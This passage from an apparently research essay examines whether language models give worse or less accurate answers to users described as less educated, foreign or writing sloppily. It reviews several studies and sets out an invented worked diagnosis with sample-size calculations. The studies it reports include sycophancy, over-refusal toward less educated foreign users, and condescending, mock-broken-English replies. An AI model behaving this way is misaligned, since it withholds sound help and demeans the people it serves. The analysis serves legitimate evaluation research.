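| Llama 3, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
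| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |

Only Claude did worse for the less educated user in every pair. The gap was about 2.4 points on each test for the Americans, but 11 points on TruthfulQA and more than 25 on SciQ for the Iranians. GPT-4's scores barely changed. Every biography lowered Llama 3's SciQ score, by between 12 and 23 points, and Llama 3 did better for the less educated American than for the educated one. Its drop looks more like an effect of adding irrelevant text than a response to the user's education.

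Other biographies had wider effects. With less educated users from the United States, Iran and China, GPT-4's SciQ score fell from 96.2% to between 93.1% and 94.1%, and Claude's fell from 95.6% to between 79.8% and 92.3%. Among highly educated users, country made a clear difference only for Claude, whose TruthfulQA score was 82.2% for a Chinese man and 72.3% for an Iranian woman. Scores fell most for less educated users who were also non-native English speakers.

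Claude lost some points by refusing to answer. Across the tests, it declined to answer less educated foreign users 10.9% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Refusing is a different failure from choosing a wrong answer, but a score that counts only correct answers combines the two.

The questions were always free of errors, but the biographies may not have been. The researchers had GPT-4 write some of them in the first person for somebody who "speaks poor English", and told it to make others sound the way the person would realistically say it in English. The biographies of non-native speakers may therefore have varied the quality of the writing along with the person described. The crossed design is meant to separate the two. The American pair is the cleanest comparison of education, and its effects were small.

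A replication found that the user's described education made almost no difference. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, 750 reasoning tasks that they had checked by hand, along with biographies of "very educated" and "very uneducated" users. Each kind of biography lowered accuracy by about one point on average, and the models scored 0.1 points higher for the uneducated user.

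The two results may be compatible, because the replication used no questions from TruthfulQA. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues divided that test into ordinary questions and questions designed to trick models, GPT-4 and Llama 3 were significantly less accurate for less educated users only on the trick questions. Perhaps the description of the user matters mainly when there is a popular wrong answer. Quality matching predicts this, but so does the hypothesis that the model tells less educated users what it expects them to believe.

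### Why this isn't enough to identify sycophancy

These studies show that a model's accuracy can depend on how the user is described to it, but they don't show that the model is trying to please that user.

The wrong answers do not easily meet the test from Li and colleagues, which requires a shift towards the user's views. A user who says they left school early has arguably expressed a view of themselves, but a model doesn't affirm that view by choosing the wrong answer to a chemistry question. One would have to show that this user was likely to believe those particular wrong answers.

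Claude's refusals fit sycophancy even less well. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues examined them, they found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. Some of these replies were in mock broken English. People generally dislike being mocked, so this is a strange result for a model trained to please. It looks more like the model is imitating the voice of the person described, although a habit of talking down to people would also produce it.

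Helpfully adjusting to the reader's level can't explain the wrong answers either, because both tests were multiple-choice and a wrong option is no easier for a beginner to read than the right one.

Lost knowledge is also unlikely to explain the worse answers. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.3 70B that the user had one of 18 identities, including three levels of education. The model's accuracy on TruthfulQA differed by up to 3.8 points between identities. But classifiers applied to its internal activations could separate true answers from false ones 86–87% of the time for every identity. The model seems to have kept the relevant knowledge and used it differently. Quality matching and sycophancy both require the model to keep that knowledge, so the result doesn't favor either explanation.

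### Can a model infer education from writing?

Sycophancy and reader adaptation can explain a bad answer to a misspelled question only if the model infers something about the writer from the spelling. There is good evidence that models infer a lot about people from their text, but less evidence that they infer education from spelling.

*Language Models Model Us*, a post from a 2024 research project, reports that GPT-3.5 could accurately infer demographic facts about people from their essays alone. Commenters on the post describe base models naming the author of an anonymous passage. These comments are anecdotes, but they suggest that the ability comes from pretraining, which would make sense if identifying the author helps predict the next word. So a base model's answers to sloppy prompts could also get worse because the model first infers something about the writer.

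Chen, Wu and colleagues (*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, 2024) looked inside LLaMA2-Chat-13B for inferences about the user's education. They had language models write 4,500 conversations with users at three levels of education, then trained simple classifiers called probes to predict the level from the chat model's activations. The best probe was 96% accurate on conversations not used in training.

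The probe may have been detecting something other than writing style. GPT-4 couldn't conclusively judge the users' education from the same conversations unless it was stated outright. The invented users may have mentioned their schooling or asked about topics stereotypical of their education level. A fairer test would use the same question with and without misspellings and check whether the probe's output changes.

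Chen, Wu and colleagues also altered the representation to see whether the answers changed. They pushed the activations towards more or less education on 30 questions, and GPT-4 correctly matched every pair of answers to the intended levels. They did the same for social class, and one answer changed in more than style. The model at first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but it said there were no direct flights when the researchers set the user's status to low. A richer user would have got the right answer, so adapting to the user made the answer worse.

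A change inside the model doesn't always affect the answer. Fuentes and Mueller found that mentioning a user's race could shift a model's internal estimate of expertise while the reading level of its answers stayed about the same. Detecting "less educated" with a probe after a typo would therefore show that an inference is possible, but not that it caused the bad answer. To test that, researchers would need to restore the estimate to its level for the clean question and see whether the answer recovers.

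### Style and description have different effects

Researchers sometimes use a description of a person as a stand-in for how that person writes. The best evidence against this comes from experiments on race and dialect. A dialect has its own consistent grammar, so it isn't careless writing, but these experiments show whether models react the same way to how people write as to who they say they are.

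Tonneau and colleagues tested LLaMA 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 on 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. They signalled that a user was Black through a name, an explicit label, earlier conversations, or African American Vernacular English. For each signal, they measured how the answers differed from those to the same request without it. The changes caused by names and labels had a correlation of about 0.84, where 1 would mean that the same questions were affected in the same way. The changes caused by dialect had a correlation of only about 0.49 with those caused by the other signals. Answers for Black and white users given the same kind of signal were far more alike, with a correlation of about 0.98, so the kind of signal mattered more than the group it indicated.

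A prompt's style and its description of the writer can have opposite effects. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete 2,219 sentences on sensitive subjects. Saying "I'm Black" made the models refuse more often. Writing the request in African American Vernacular English reduced refusals to almost none, and the completions were slightly closer to the original Wikipedia text than those for standard English. But no prompt combined a description with a dialect, so the study can't show what happens when the two conflict, such as when a prompt full of spelling mistakes says its writer is a pharmacist.

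Writing style can also lower accuracy when the prompt doesn't describe the user. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) reports that models of every family and size tested reasoned worse about questions in African American Vernacular English than about the same questions in standard English. Splitting both versions into single characters didn't narrow the gap, so unfamiliar tokens are unlikely to be the cause. A classifier could also identify the dialect from the model's activations just before the answer. The model might be reacting to the kind of person it infers or to the kind of text, and the study doesn't separate the two.

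### Adapting over a conversation

Longer conversations give a model more information about the user. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, placed each of 8,011 real conversations from 1,396 people before new questions whose answers shouldn't depend on who was asking. Both Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B changed their answers with the user's ethnicity and gender, in some areas on more than half of the questions.

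This figure partly reflects the choice of questions, because for medicine and law the researchers picked the ones each model was least sure about. The title also slightly overstates the evidence. People from different groups differ in what they talk about as well as how they write, so some of the effect may come from the topics of the earlier conversations. Isolating style would require rewriting the same conversation in a careless style.

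In ordinary use, models seem to overestimate users' expertise more often than they underestimate it. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) examined 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot and compared the expertise users showed with the expertise the answers assumed. The answers assumed too much expertise in 57.4% of conversations and too little in 4.2%. This makes adaptation to the reader a less likely cause of thin answers in general, though many of the people who spell badly may be among the few users whose expertise was underestimated.

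Asking the model why it gave a short answer won't help much. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), a study of how stereotypes about a user build up over a dialogue, cites earlier evidence that models don't report tailoring their answers in this way, so its own experiments use probes as well as questions.

### When somebody else makes the claim

The third-party prompt in the crossed design comes from research on wrong beliefs. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a finding that models defer more to opinions stated in the first person than in the third, whatever expertise the user claims. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) likewise found that stating an opinion had a strong effect, while the user's stated expertise had almost none. If that holds generally, it shouldn't matter much whether the wrong belief in the crossed design comes from an expert or a novice.

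*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) is the most thorough recent test of why models give way, and it complicates the usual account. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad took multiple-choice questions that GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 could answer correctly, added a sentence endorsing a wrong option, and varied only whose opinion it was. The user's opinion swayed the models more than an unnamed acquaintance's did, but a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool swayed them far more than the user. When the user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers usually sided with the source.

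They also tested whether the models were tailoring their answers to the user. In half of the prompts, they told the model that the user would see its answer, and in the other half that only a private grader would. The user's mistake had about the same effect in both. To check that the models hadn't ignored this information, the researchers added a points game in which the best move depended on who would see the reply.

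These results suggest that models often adopt a user's mistake because they treat it as evidence, rather than out of sycophancy. The drop in performance when a user states a wrong belief therefore doesn't measure sycophancy alone. A researcher should also test the same belief attributed to an acquaintance, and treat only the additional drop when the user holds it as specific to the user.

The same reasoning applies to sloppy writing. If a misspelled question lowers the quality of the answer just as much when a pharmacist copies it from a customer's note as when the customer asks it directly, the model is responding to the text, whoever wrote it.

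### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a developer measures how much sloppy writing in prompts lowers a model's accuracy at three stages of training. The drop is 8 points in the base model, 4 after instruction tuning and still 4 after preference training. This suggests that the model inherited the effect from pretraining and that instruction tuning halved it. In another model, the drops are 0, 1 and 6 points. Five of the final six points appeared during preference training, which makes sycophancy a possible cause.

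Before interpreting either pattern, the developer needs enough questions to tell these drops from chance. Suppose sloppy writing turns 8% of the answers from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, a net drop of four points. Because the model answers each question in both versions, the relevant test is McNemar's, which uses only the questions where the result changed. For 80% power at the 5% significance level (an 80% chance of detecting a drop this large, and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none), the number of questions is:

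n = [1.96 × √(b + c) + 0.84 × √(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)²

Here b is the share of answers that turn wrong, 0.08, and c is the share that turn right, 0.04. The formula gives 586, so about 590 paired questions should be enough. In a typical run, about 47 answers would turn wrong and 24 would turn right.

Detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 76% by comparing the two totals, without pairing the questions, would take about 1,700 questions in each version. Vaugrante and colleagues appear to have compared totals this way, so they could have missed a small effect of education. A sensible minimum for telling a drop of 8 points from a drop of 4 would be roughly 1,200 questions.

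We could run the crossed design on the final version of the model with drops of 0, 1 and 6 points. The table gives two invented sets of results, as percentages of correct answers.

| Prompt | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean question, no description | 80 | 80 |
| Sloppy question, no description | 74 | 74 |
| Clean question, expert | 80 | 80 |
| Clean question, novice | 75 | 79 |
| Sloppy question, expert | 79 | 74 |
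| Sloppy question, novice | 74 | 73 |
| Sloppy question from a third party, expert user | 79 | 74 |

In result A, being a novice lowers the score by five points whether the writing is clean or sloppy, while sloppy writing lowers it by only one point once the model is told who is asking. Most of the loss also disappears when the misspellings are someone else's. The model probably treated bad spelling as a sign of a novice and gave novices worse answers. The remaining explanations are sycophancy and reader adaptation.

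In result B, sloppy writing lowers scores by six points for experts and novices alike, even when a third party wrote the question. The model isn't responding to the user, so sycophancy is a poor explanation even though the drop appeared during preference training. Lost information is also an unlikely cause, because the base model answered the same misspelled questions with no drop in score. Preference training may instead have made the model less able to handle errors in the prompt, or passed on a habit of the models that wrote the preferred responses.

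The third-party prompt can also change the conclusion about the model with drops of 8, 4 and 4 points. Suppose the drops were 8, 4 and 0 when a third party wrote the sloppy question. The final 4-point drop would then depend on the user having written the question, so it probably wouldn't be a remnant of the original effect. Preference training would seem to have removed what was left of that effect and added a new one of the same size.

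Quality matching might shrink when the sloppy text is a quoted note, because somebody else's writing may be weaker evidence about the quality of the reply than the user's own message. The prompt in which the expert writes the sloppy question can check for this. If answers get worse with that prompt but not with the third-party one, the quotation itself may have made the difference.

### Asking for expert work

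Another simple check is to add an explicit request to both versions of the question, such as "Give the answer a specialist would want, including every serious risk." If the reply to the sloppy version now mentions the kidneys, the model had the knowledge and could work out the question, which rules out lost information as the main cause.

Reader adaptation predicts a nearly full recovery, because the user has now said what kind of answer they need. Sycophancy predicts about the same, because a thorough answer would please this user. Quality matching predicts a smaller recovery, because the sloppy text is still in the prompt. Telling Codex to write correct code helped only a little when the examples in its prompt had bugs.

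The request has to go into the clean version too, because it may also change the answers to clean questions. Suppose it raises accuracy from 80% to 81% on clean questions and from 74% to 80% on sloppy ones. The gap between them shrinks from six points to one, so the request removed five points of the loss from sloppiness. If accuracy on sloppy questions had also risen by only one point, the request would have helped in general without reducing that loss.

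Asking for expert work is better than telling the model that it is an expert. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), expert personas lowered MMLU scores in all four subject areas, as well as ratings for coding, mathematics and the humanities on a test of written answers. Vaugrante and colleagues saw an average gain of one point from such personas, which wasn't statistically significant. A persona could therefore fail to improve the answer to a sloppy question, or make it worse, for reasons unrelated to the spelling.

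To separate sycophancy from reader adaptation after a full recovery, the developer can check what the original answer left out. A good answer for someone with no medical training would drop the technical terms but keep the warning about the kidneys, which that person needs more than a pharmacist does. If the warning was missing, the developer can repeat the sloppy question and tell the model that only an independent grader will read the answer. A model that learned to satisfy undemanding readers might now include the warning, though another answer without it wouldn't rule out sycophancy.
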